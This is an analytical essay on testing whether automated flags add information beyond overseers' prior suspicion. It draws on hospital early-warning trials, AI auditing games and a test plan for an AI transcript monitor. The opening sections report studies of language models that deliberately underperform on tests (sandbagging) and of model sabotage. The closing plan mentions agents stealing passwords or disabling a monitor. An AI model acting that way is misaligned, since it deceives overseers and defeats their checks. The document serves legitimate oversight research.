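A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because narrow training tends to leave a trace in a model's internal activity that is unrelated to the conversation, and an auditor can look for that trace. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. One model, for instance, misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables.

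In one study, an AI agent was given a transcript and asked to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three interpretability tools that had helped in audits of planted faults, including both kinds of autoencoder, did not improve predictions compared with reading the transcript alone. The result held with agents from three companies. The tools may still be useful in audits, because predicting the effect of a given change is a different task from discovering an unknown fault. But the result is a good reason not to assume that gains on planted faults carry over.

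Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the tool's output led researchers to faulty training examples. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This is close to a direct test of whether the tool is redundant. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the autoencoder. Guesses still need checking, though, and a tool that puts the right one first can save an investigator a lot of that work.

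Planting a behaviour can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, used a gentler method to retrain 80 of the Pando models to follow the same rules, because the original training had damaged their general abilities. One of the interpretability tools tended to improve more at revealing a model's rule when the model had regained more of those abilities.

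Faults designed to deceive are even harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors tried to pick out models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The opposing team gave the honest models strange habits to provoke false alarms. After a combined 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly and had accused all three honest ones. After another 80 hours, in which they were allowed to retrain the models, they classified two correctly.

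### What auditors expect, and how few models they see

Auditors in these games know that somebody may have planted something, so they start out much more suspicious than in ordinary work. The true proportion of saboteurs in the January audit was 60%. Evidence that raises an auditor's suspicion from 60% to 97% would raise it to only 18% in a routine audit where they started at 1%. Bowman's examples of open sabotage were probably strong enough to convince anyone, but weaker evidence could lead auditors to make an accusation in a game when they might dismiss the same evidence in ordinary work.

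High prior suspicion also affects how hard people look and which tools are useful to them. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) needs examples of an unwanted behaviour to detect it. An auditor who already suspects a particular fault could use the method to check for it, but the method would not alert anyone to a fault they hadn't thought of.

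The human audits are also very small. Catching all three saboteurs is weak evidence of a high detection rate, and two benign models are far too few to estimate the rate of false accusations. AuditBench has far more attempts, 896 for each set of tools, but they cover only 14 behaviours in versions of one underlying model, and the auditor is always an AI agent. Its results are the best available measure of what a tool adds for that agent, but no published audit has made the same comparison with human auditors.

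## Studies that switch flags on or off

AuditBench gave its auditing agents the same job with and without each tool. Hospitals can similarly show a flag to staff on some wards, hide it from staff on others, and compare how the patients fare. The difference in outcomes includes benefits that v(A|H) leaves out, and any harm from people misusing the flag.

### CONCERN and the nurse's worry

A nurse who is worried about a patient tends to check on them more often than the rules require and to write more in the record. The nurse may have noticed that the patient's skin is paler or that their blood pressure takes longer to recover after turning over. But other staff rarely look at these extra comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (2021). CONCERN, an early-warning system that researchers developed with two American health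 systems, turns the pattern of extra charting into a flag for everyone looking after the patient.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describe how it works:

1. The software reads what nurses have entered in the record. It looks at how often they took vital signs, commented on a reading, gave an as-needed drug, withheld a drug or wrote a note, and at what the notes contain.
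2. A model trained on past patients turns this pattern into a risk of deterioration.
3. A green, yellow or red icon appears beside the patient's name in the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The designers aimed for 2–3% of patients to be red and 20–25% yellow.
4. Anyone on the team can click the icon to see what contributed to the score.

In past records, CONCERN predicted deterioration about as well as a common score based on vital signs, but 42 hours earlier. Kamran and colleagues saw clinicians' actions as contaminating a model's inputs, whereas CONCERN uses them deliberately. A red icon will seldom surprise the nurse whose charting produced it, but it may be the first sign of trouble for a doctor who covers several wards or for the nurse on the next shift.

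### Deaths and intensive care in the CONCERN trial

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested the icon for a year at each health system. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units, and staff could see the icon in 37 of them. They assigned whole units rather than individual patients because a nurse or doctor who had seen the icon for one patient might treat the next one differently. The icon made no sound, and the hospitals' rules for responding to a deteriorating patient stayed the same.

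| First event during the stay | Icon visible (33,024 stays) | Icon hidden (27,869 stays) | Adjusted change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | −35.6% |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | −7.5% |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | +24.9% |

The trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* gives the same percentages and an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, although the averages in the 2024 paper, 6.6 and 7.2 days, differ by only about 9%. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

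NEJM Journal Watch calculates from the raw death rates that the icon prevented one death for every 250 patients. That is probably too favourable, because the group without the icon had more intensive care units (12, against nine), and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. The adjusted figure of 35.6% accounts for time in intensive care. Its 95% confidence interval is 22% to 47%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

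How the researchers counted deaths is a bigger worry. They counted a death only if it was the first event of the stay, so a patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later counted as a transfer. The icon increased transfers, so it could have reduced the number of recorded deaths without saving anyone. The adjusted figures imply roughly 100 fewer deaths than expected in the units with the icon, and roughly 100 more transfers. The counting rule could explain the whole reduction in deaths only if nearly all of the extra patients transferred later died, which is hard to believe. If a quarter of them died, it would explain about a quarter of the reduction.

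The trial also excluded patients who had an order not to resuscitate before any of these events. If the icon led doctors to discuss such orders sooner, some patients who were going to die would not have been counted. This is plausible, since *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports that these orders increased from 99 to 135 after a British hospital introduced automatic notifications.

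CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, interprets the extra transfers as timely responses to patients who were getting worse. That fits with the lower number of deaths, but staff who could see the icon decided whom to transfer, and the count doesn't show how many of those patients needed intensive care.

I expect the true reduction in deaths to be smaller than a third. Even so, CONCERN is the best evidence that a flag can help by passing on what one staff member already suspects.

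### Predicting trouble from clinicians' pages

Staff also express worry in the short pager messages they send each other. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 1.5 million such messages about patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The model used the ten most recent messages about a patient to predict whether the patient would need an emergency team, move unexpectedly to intensive care or have a cardiac arrest.

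The researchers compared the score based on the pages with Epic's Deterioration Index, which uses data such as vital signs and laboratory results. For events in the next 12 hours, the AUROC was 0.72 for the pages alone, 0.77 for the index and 0.80 for the two together. When each flagged about 2% of harmless cases, the index caught 17% of events and the combination caught 25%. The two scores were only moderately correlated (about 0.3), so the pages evidently contained information that the index lacked.

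The pages therefore add useful information to the index, but they may not add to what the people who wrote and received them already knew. The intended users are rapid response teams, the emergency staff whom wards call when a patient deteriorates, and they may not have seen any of the messages. The model also depends on staff having sent a page, and in 54% of the deterioration events they had sent no new page about the patient in the previous six hours.

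Some of the model's accuracy may come from messages that mention a decision to escalate. To limit this, the researchers removed messages from the three hours before each event, but they acknowledge that some leakage may remain. The combined model still missed three-quarters of events. Nobody has tested whether showing its score to a rapid response team helps patients.

### TREWS and the doctors who confirm its flags

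Many evaluations compare patients by how staff responded to a flag, without randomly hiding any flags. The best-known examples concern TREWS, a sepsis tool at five Johns Hopkins hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, D.C., area. When it flags a patient, a doctor or other prescriber can open the flag and record whether they think the patient has sepsis.

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) reports that TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits over two years. Staff evaluated 89% of the flags, compared with typical response rates of 6% to 45% in earlier studies of similar tools. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the flags they evaluated.

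A confirmed flag may still be redundant, and it is not always correct. About half of the patients whose flags doctors confirmed did not meet the sepsis criteria that researchers later applied to their records. Among patients who did meet the criteria, doctors dismissed 29% of the flags they evaluated. They dismissed flags more often when the patient lacked typical symptoms, which is also when a flag is most likely to alert them to something they didn't already suspect.

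Patients with sepsis received their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner when a doctor confirmed the flag within three hours than when the doctor dismissed it or nobody evaluated it. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients but could not adjust for what the doctors already suspected.

For example, suppose TREWS flags 100 patients with sepsis and has no effect on anyone's treatment. In 50 cases the doctor already suspects sepsis, confirms the flag and orders antibiotics after one hour. In the other 50 the doctor has doubts, dismisses the flag and orders antibiotics after three hours. Patients with confirmed flags would then get antibiotics two hours earlier than the others, even though the flags had no effect. The finding that patients with promptly confirmed TREWS flags also died less often has the same weakness.

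*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomised Korean trial published in 2026, compared flagged patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with those whom staff did not. Cardiac arrests were about half as common in the first group (1.06% against 2.07%). But a patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond would fall into the second group, which would make responding look protective even if it had no effect.

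Researchers can estimate a flag's effect without randomisation by comparing patients who score just above its threshold with patients who score just below. The two groups are much alike, but only the first sets off the flag. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this approach with 9,938 patients at one American hospital. According to the study's summary, the flag and the response that went with it cut emergency team calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, who are not the most obviously ill.

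The number of transfers to intensive care is a poor measure of whether a flag helped. Fewer transfers count as a success here, while supporters of CONCERN count more transfers as a success. Both could be right, since early treatment on the ward can make intensive care unnecessary, and early recognition can get a patient there sooner.

### Randomised trials with mixed results

The largest randomised trial of a sepsis flag is SCREEN, which Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) ran in five Saudi hospitals. The software flagged patients who had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. At first it recorded the flags on every ward but showed them to no one. The researchers then made the flags visible on a few more wards about every two months, in random order, until staff on every ward could see them.

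According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of the 29,442 patients on wards with visible flags died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of the 30,613 on wards without them. After adjustment for ward and date, the risk of death was 15% lower with the flags. Sensible Medicine criticises the published article for not discussing the difference between the unadjusted and adjusted results.

This kind of trial needs the adjustment because most of the patients with visible flags came later, and the Covid-19 pandemic was changing who was in hospital. Covid was present on admission in 11.8% of patients on the wards with visible flags and 5.2% of the others. The flags may therefore have prevented deaths in a sicker group of patients, but the 15% then depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the flags from that of the pandemic. However, only 14.6% of patients on the wards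 with visible flags met the criteria for a flag, against 17.6% on the others, which doesn't fit the idea of a sicker group. Nurses may have charted differently, though, once they knew that a reading could set off an alert.

The visible flags changed treatment. Among patients who met the criteria, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the flag, compared with 6.8% when they could not. Some outcomes were worse with visible flags, including emergency calls for cardiac arrest, new kidney dialysis and infections with *C. difficile*, a bowel bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment.

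*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven randomised studies from before SCREEN, with a total of 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with a flag, but the confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients also received antibiotics about five minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not significant either. These studies are too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

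*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies of emergency departments and found a similar reduction, 19%, with a much narrower margin of error. However, pooling studies without randomisation can give a precise answer that is wrong. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, an analysis of 718,000 patients in English hospitals, shows one way this can happen. Deaths fell at every hospital group after it introduced its new system, but some of the fall continued an earlier trend. After the researchers adjusted for the trend, the reduction was significant in two of the three groups that had introduced sepsis screening.

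Some flags have shown no benefit. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of patients' changing risk on an 85-bed heart ward. Across 10,422 visits, the display made no significant difference to deaths, emergency transfers or other crises. The display did not require a response, but neither did the CONCERN icon, so passivity alone can't explain why the display failed.

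The staff may have spoiled the comparison because they liked the display. They moved 11% of patients into or out of beds that had it, and tended to give those beds to sicker patients. Keim-Malpass and colleagues removed these patients from the analysis when they were transferred, so the trial lost some of the patients for whom the display was most likely to matter.

A flag based on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) did better. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, in which software warned physicians about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings died, compared with 4.3% in the group without them. High-risk patients received more intensive care when their physicians got the warning, but the researchers could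 not say exactly how the warnings prevented deaths.

*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports 21% fewer cardiac arrests on wards after three Korean hospitals introduced a flag at different times, without randomisation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) have published the plan for a randomised trial in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. The trial will introduce such a flag in stages, as SCREEN did.

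### How a redundant flag can still help

These trials can show that a flag saves lives without showing why. The electrocardiogram software probably gave physicians new information, since it can find patterns that people don't see, while CONCERN repackaged what nurses already thought. Both reduced deaths, so death counts alone can't show whether a flag added new information.

The flags also came with other changes. The plan for CONCERN included about half an hour of training for staff on the units with the icon, as well as posters and reference cards. Staff in SCREEN also received training and had to acknowledge and document their response, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Telling staff to recheck a few randomly chosen patients might have prevented some deaths too, but none of these trials included a group that did this. Where a flag brings in an emergency team, the extra staff may help whether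 or not the flag is accurate. A null result is just as hard to interpret, because staff may have already known everything in the flag or may have ignored it.

A flag could help in at least four ways even when somebody already has the information in it. The best evidence is for reaching a second person, and it comes from CONCERN, in which the doctor learns from the flag what the nurse already knows. In the British hospital that Subbe and colleagues studied, the software sent abnormal vital signs straight to a rapid response team, so ward staff no longer had to make the call. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%), but the study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them.

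A flag could also prompt someone to act on a suspicion they already have, especially if it requires a response. SCREEN gives this idea some support. Its flags used only three signs, all of which staff had already recorded, yet the share of flagged patients who received fluids promptly more than doubled. But *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the trial's protocol, shows that each flag went to the bedside nurse, the nurse in charge and the medical team, so some of the effect may have come from alerting a second person. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a flag, compared with about 60% without one. That is good evidence of faster treatment, but the doctors may also have learned something from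 the flag.

The evidence that flags give junior staff the authority to escalate is mostly indirect. A nurse who is reluctant to wake a senior doctor just to say that a patient "doesn't look right" may find it easier to report a red score. Perhaps for this reason, some nurses in the Philadelphia survey by Ginestra and colleagues acted on flags that had given them no new information. *Reduction in omission events after implementing a Rapid Response System*, a review of deaths in a surgical department, found that failures to escalate seemed to become less common after vital signs became easier to see and staff had a protocol for calling an emergency team. The protocol may have mattered more than the display. No trial described here separates the effect of giving staff authority from the effect of giving them information.

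Finally, a flag can make up for a lapse of attention. A nurse who notices a low blood pressure may forget it after an emergency in the next bed. The hospital trials don't show how often flags catch such lapses, but the evidence from colonoscopy is clearer. Software marks possible polyps on the video the doctor is watching, and randomised trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas (polyps that can become cancerous) with this help. Doctors would recognise many of these adenomas once they looked at the right part of the screen, so much of the benefit probably comes from directing their attention.

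### Colonoscopy before and after routine AI use

Doctors who rely on such software may pay less attention when they work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those the same doctors performed without AI in the three months after. Once AI was available, the examination date determined whether a doctor used it.

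| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after adjusting for the patients' age and sex and for other factors. If it reflects a change in the doctors, then in about one patient in 17 they missed adenomas that they would have found a few months earlier.

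The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without it. The patients may have differed in ways that the records don't show. The doctors may also have been busier, since the study includes 795 colonoscopies from the first three months and 1,382 from the second. A heavier workload could lower detection by itself.

The bottom row of the table adds to the doubt. Doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had before it was introduced, although AI usually raises the detection rate. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Relying on AI may also have made the doctors so much worse at searching that the software couldn't make up for it, but three months is a short time for that to happen to doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may not have lost any skill,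 and may simply have searched less carefully on days without AI because they had got used to having it.

If the AI did cause the fall, that fall would distort any trial that switches a flag on and off among people who already use it. After the AI arrived, the detection rate was 2.9 points higher with it than without it, which would make the software seem helpful. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the doctors' unaided rate before it arrived. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

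## How to test a tool against the overseer's prior suspicion

The easiest way to test what a flag adds is to run the tool without showing anyone its output, but evaluators must then guess what staff already suspected. Asking staff removes some of the guesswork, and withholding flags at random removes more. All three methods miss problems that nobody noticed, unless someone also investigates a random sample of cases that seemed fine.

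### Silent running

In a silent trial, the finished tool runs on live data while its predictions stay hidden from staff. Silent trials can show whether results arrive early enough for anyone to act on them, according to *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials on AI that reads tissue slides.

To test a tool against prior suspicion, the evaluator first writes down what will count as staff recognising the problem, such as the first order for a blood culture. They then compare the time of that recognition with the time of each flag. The flags are hidden from everyone, so they can't have influenced the staff.

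The main fault is the recognition proxy. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, compare four kinds.

| Proxy | Example | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written suspicion | A ward note that mentions a possible leak after surgery | Staff may write it late or never |
| Test order | Blood culture or scan | May be routine |
| Treatment | Antibiotics or a move to intensive care | Comes after staff have made a decision |
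| Formal record | Diagnosis code | May come days after the first concern |

A late proxy flatters the tool, so Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with other plausible proxies.

Most published silent trials have not measured what a tool adds to the overseer's prior suspicion. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials from 2015 to 2025. Most reported AUROC, positive predictive value and similar measures, and far fewer checked the tool's output against what was wrong with the patients.

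### Asking for a probability before showing the flag

If overseers enter how likely they think a problem is before the software shows them the flag, researchers don't have to infer that suspicion from the overseers' orders. Singapore General Hospital used this sequence to test a chatbot for staff who prepare patients for surgery. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) reports that five nurses and five junior doctors had to finalise their own decisions before they could ask the chatbot a question.

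A probability is more informative than a decision, but only if the scale suits rare problems. A nurse who has to choose between 0%, 10% and 20% can't record the difference between a one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-twenty risk, and a flag can matter most at that end of the scale. Options such as 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% would work better. The evaluator should also check whether the estimates match actual rates, by counting what share of the cases that nurses put at 5% turned out to be real problems.

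The main fault of this method is that the question may prompt people to look for a problem they weren't thinking about.

### Withholding a random share of flags

The software can show the overseer a random selection of the tool's flags and record the ones it hides. Only chance determines whether a patient's flag is shown or hidden, so a lasting difference in treatment or survival between the two groups can be attributed to showing the flags. Hiding individual flags also limits the comparison to flagged patients, whereas a trial that randomises whole wards includes many patients the tool never flags.

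A trial that hides some patients' flags can make the flags seem less useful than they are, because staff who see one patient's flag may also look harder at patients whose flags are hidden. The CONCERN trial randomised whole units to limit this spillover.

The main problem with withholding warnings is ethical. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that it complicates informed consent and equipoise, the requirement that researchers be genuinely unsure which group will do better. Withholding warnings becomes hard to justify once there is good evidence that they help.

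A hospital can limit the risk by delaying flags instead of suppressing them. It might delay one in ten moderate flags by an hour, show every severe flag immediately, and let an independent committee stop the test. If staff order antibiotics within that hour for 60% of the sepsis patients whose flags are delayed, immediate flags could have led staff to order them at most an hour sooner for that 60%.

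The test takes longer if the hospital delays only a small share of flags. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of sepsis patients who get prompt treatment, the hospital would need about 217 correct flags in the delayed group. If one flag in five is correct and the hospital delays one in ten, the tool has to raise nearly 11,000 flags to reach that number. Someone who doesn't know which flags staff saw should decide which were correct, because seeing a flag can lead staff to make a diagnosis.

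### Whether asking creates suspicion

In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, giving a first opinion did not seem to change how radiologists used the AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because those radiologists were already studying the X-ray, whereas a nurse with six patients may not be thinking about sepsis until asked about it.

A hospital can measure the effect of the question by randomising it separately from the flag. These invented figures show the share of flagged sepsis patients who get antibiotics within three hours.

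| | Flag hidden | Flag shown | Effect of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Question first | 58% | 62% | 4 points |

If a study asked everyone the question, the flag would add 4 points instead of the 10 it adds in ordinary use. The hospital would also learn that simply asking about sepsis achieves most of what the flag does. Reliably detecting the question's 8-point effect would take about 600 sepsis patients in each group, so only a large hospital or a group of hospitals could run this test. A smaller hospital could ask about a few randomly chosen patients and use only the others to estimate the flag's effect on treatment.

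### Sampling cases that nobody suspected

Even a perfect record of suspicion and flags leaves out problems that both the overseer and the tool missed. Clinicians' decisions can also determine which cases count as real, as with Sepsis-3. *The silent trial*, on software for detecting blocked kidneys in ultrasound images, counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery, and the decision to operate depended partly on the surgeon's judgement.

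The remedy is to investigate a random sample of cases that neither the overseer nor the tool suspected. Yang and colleagues describe a careful way to do this from records. Reviewers see only the information available at a set time, such as 06:00 on the third day after pancreatic surgery, and decide whether the patient had already departed from a normal recovery. They don't know what happened later or what the tool predicted, and their sample includes patients who did and did not have complications.

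The main drawback is that estimating how many rare problems were missed takes a very large sample. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 patient-days on which nobody suspected anything and the tool raised no flag. Reviewers investigate 1,000 of them and find two missed problems, which suggests about 100 in total. With only two cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 360. If the tool had flagged 40 problems that staff didn't suspect, its sensitivity to such problems would be about 29%, but it could be as low as 10% or as high as 77%.

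### Accuracy, net benefit and hours gained

The simplest useful analysis measures the tool's accuracy separately for cases the overseer already suspected and cases they did not. In an invented example, nurses estimated the probability of sepsis for each of 10,000 patient-days before seeing any flag.

| Nurse's estimate | Real cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Share of flags that were right |
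|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 108 of 120 (90%) | 84 of 280 (30%) | 56% |
| Under 10% | 10 of 40 (25%) | 480 of 9,560 (5%) | 2% |
| All | 118 of 160 (74%) | 564 of 9,840 (6%) | 17% |

Evaluations usually publish the bottom row, which does not show that the tool caught only a quarter of the cases the nurses had missed.

Whether those ten extra cases justify 490 extra flags depends on C, the number of checks the hospital would accept to prevent one miss:

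$$\text{net benefit} = C \times \text{extra problems caught} - \text{extra checks}$$

The net benefit of following up the flags, measured in checks, is −190 if C is 30 and 510 if C is 100. The hospital should choose C before it sees the results, or show the net benefit over a range of values of C, as clinical statisticians do in decision curve analysis.

Splitting cases at 10% treats a suspicion of 11% the same as one of 90%. A pair of statistical models avoids this. One predicts the truth from the overseer's probability h alone, and the other adds the flag F, which is 1 if the tool raised a flag and 0 if not:

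$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log\frac{h}{1-h} + c\,F$$

The constants a and b correct for overseers who are consistently too worried or too relaxed. If adding F improves predictions on cases that the evaluator didn't use to fit the models, the flag carries information that the stated suspicion lacked. Guo and colleagues use the same kind of comparison and advise checking that the fitted probabilities are accurate.

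Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) show why that check matters in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. They simulated information that could never change the best decision, then shifted the log-odds of the updated probabilities by one, about the difference between 50% and 73%. After the shift, their method wrongly found decision value in 23% to 40% of cases.

Better predictions may also fail to improve decisions, as they show with 500 chest X-rays, an AI model and five radiologists. Adding a radiologist's reading to the AI's prediction greatly improved the average log loss. The researchers then looked at the 10% of cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed most. When a false alarm was as bad as a miss, the reading had no estimated decision value in 11% of these cases. When a false alarm was five times as bad, the same readings had none in 97%. The researchers studied what a person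 adds to an AI, but the same mathematics applies to what a flag adds to a person's judgment.

This affects which flags an organisation should show when people have time for only a few. With equal costs and time to review a fifth of the X-rays, choosing those where a reading was most likely to improve the decision raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. Choosing those where a reading would most improve the prediction raised it by 9 points, compared with 8 for choosing at random.

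For tools meant to speed up recognition, the evaluator can count how many hours before staff recognised each problem the tool flagged it. The average should include every real case, with zero for those the tool missed or flagged after staff had recognised them. If the tool flags 40 of 100 sepsis patients an average of four hours early, the average gain over all 100 is 1.6 hours. The gain in practice will be smaller, because staff don't respond to every flag immediately.

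A very early flag may also be a lucky guess. Yang and colleagues use the blinded reviewers to find when the patient's change first became recognisable. A flag between that time and the staff's response is good evidence that the tool detected something staff had not yet acted on. An earlier flag counts only as a prediction.

### ExpertTest and its emergency-department result

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised ExpertTest, which tests whether people know something that an algorithm's inputs leave out.

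1. Find pairs of cases with identical or nearly identical inputs.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the two human predictions.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled predictions, and repeat the whole procedure many times.
4. If the real predictions contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled ones, people must be using information that is not in the inputs.

They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, but only about 42% went on to need an urgent procedure, die within 30 days or return after being sent home. Judged by these outcomes, 55% of the doctors' decisions were right, while admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have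 been right 79% of the time. But the doctors were more cautious. They admitted 99% of the patients who had one of these outcomes, while the rule would have admitted 73%.

Alur and colleagues then matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because the two patients received the same decision or had the same outcome. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the 44 pairs should have split about evenly. The doctors evidently knew something more, perhaps who was taking blood thinners, which is not part of the score.

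To ask whether a flag adds to the human, the evaluator has to match cases on the overseer's suspicion and swap the flags. In symbols, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "given", the two tests try to reject these hypotheses:

$$\text{ExpertTest: } Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X \qquad\qquad \text{Flag test: } Y \perp F \mid H$$

Suppose an overseer reviewed 30 pairs of cases and gave both cases in each pair the same probability of being real. In each pair, one case was real and the other harmless, and the tool flagged only one of them. If the tool flagged the real case in 24 pairs and the harmless one in six, a result at least that good would occur by chance only about seven times in 10,000.

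Besides changing the symbols, reversing the test requires that the overseer state the probability before seeing the flag and that the flag stay hidden until the outcome is known. Otherwise a correct flag could prompt early treatment, prevent the bad outcome and look like an error. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't allow for decisions that affect outcomes. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts it to college advisers, whose help may change how a student does. A positive result there suggests, but doesn't prove, that advisers used knowledge from outside the student records.

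Matching on a stated probability is also less exact than matching on nine recorded facts. A nurse may put two patients at 5% and still be slightly more worried about one of them. If the tool flags that one, it will appear to add information the nurse already had. Matching on blood pressure and time of day as well would help, but would leave fewer pairs. A follow-up, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), uses larger groups of cases that an algorithm can't tell apart and tests whether human judgements predict the outcomes within each group. A similar test could check whether a tool's flags predict the outcomes within groups of cases that overseers can't tell apart.

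### A test plan for an AI transcript monitor

Suppose an AI company's reviewers can read 50 transcripts a week, and the company wants to know within 25 weeks what its offline monitor adds. Its test plan has to cover both the reviewers and the employees who ran the agents, because they start out knowing different things.

Before telling an employee about a flag, the company asks the employee how likely it is that the agent did something reportable, and whether they have already reported or fixed it. It asks the same about randomly chosen unflagged sessions, so that being asked doesn't reveal a flag. Reviewers read each transcript without the monitor's score or explanation, give a probability and say whether they would escalate the case. They then see the monitor's output and answer again. Of each week's 50 transcripts, 44 have real flags, five are unflagged ones chosen at random and one is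 a planted case.

The company sends reviewers their real flags immediately. It withholds a randomly chosen half of the low-severity flags from the employee for two days, to see whether the employee notices the problem without being told. It tells everyone immediately about signs of continuing harm, such as stolen passwords or a disabled monitor.

Over 25 weeks the reviewers read 1,100 transcripts with real flags. If they confirm 30 problems and employees already knew about 19, the monitor has found 11 new problems, or one per 100 reviews. The company should decide beforehand how many reviews it is willing to do to find one new problem. If reviewers find nothing in the 125 unflagged transcripts, that rules out only problems that affect more than about 2.4% of unflagged sessions.

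Serious incidents are too rare to study this way. To estimate the monitor's detection rate to within ten percentage points, the company needs about 100 real incidents that employees missed. At four serious incidents a year, collecting them would take at least 25 years, so the company has to plant some incidents.

The company could have agents in 200 ordinary sessions do something harmless that looks like misconduct, such as copying a fake password file to a test server. It could then safely hide the flags on these sessions from employees for two days to see what each of them notices unaided. The results might look like this.

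| | Employee noticed | Employee did not notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flagged | 85 | 65 | 150 |
| Monitor missed | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The monitor's stand-alone sensitivity is 75%. It caught 94% of the cases that employees noticed but only 59% of those they didn't, with a margin of error of about nine points. The 59% figure is the better measure of what the monitor adds.

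Only 25 of the planted cases go to reviewers, because reviewers who see a test every day will start to expect one. If they escalate 20 of the 25, their true escalation rate is probably between 59% and 93%. The company should also record how many of the 150 flagged cases its normal selection process would have sent to a reviewer, since forcing a case into the queue skips that step.

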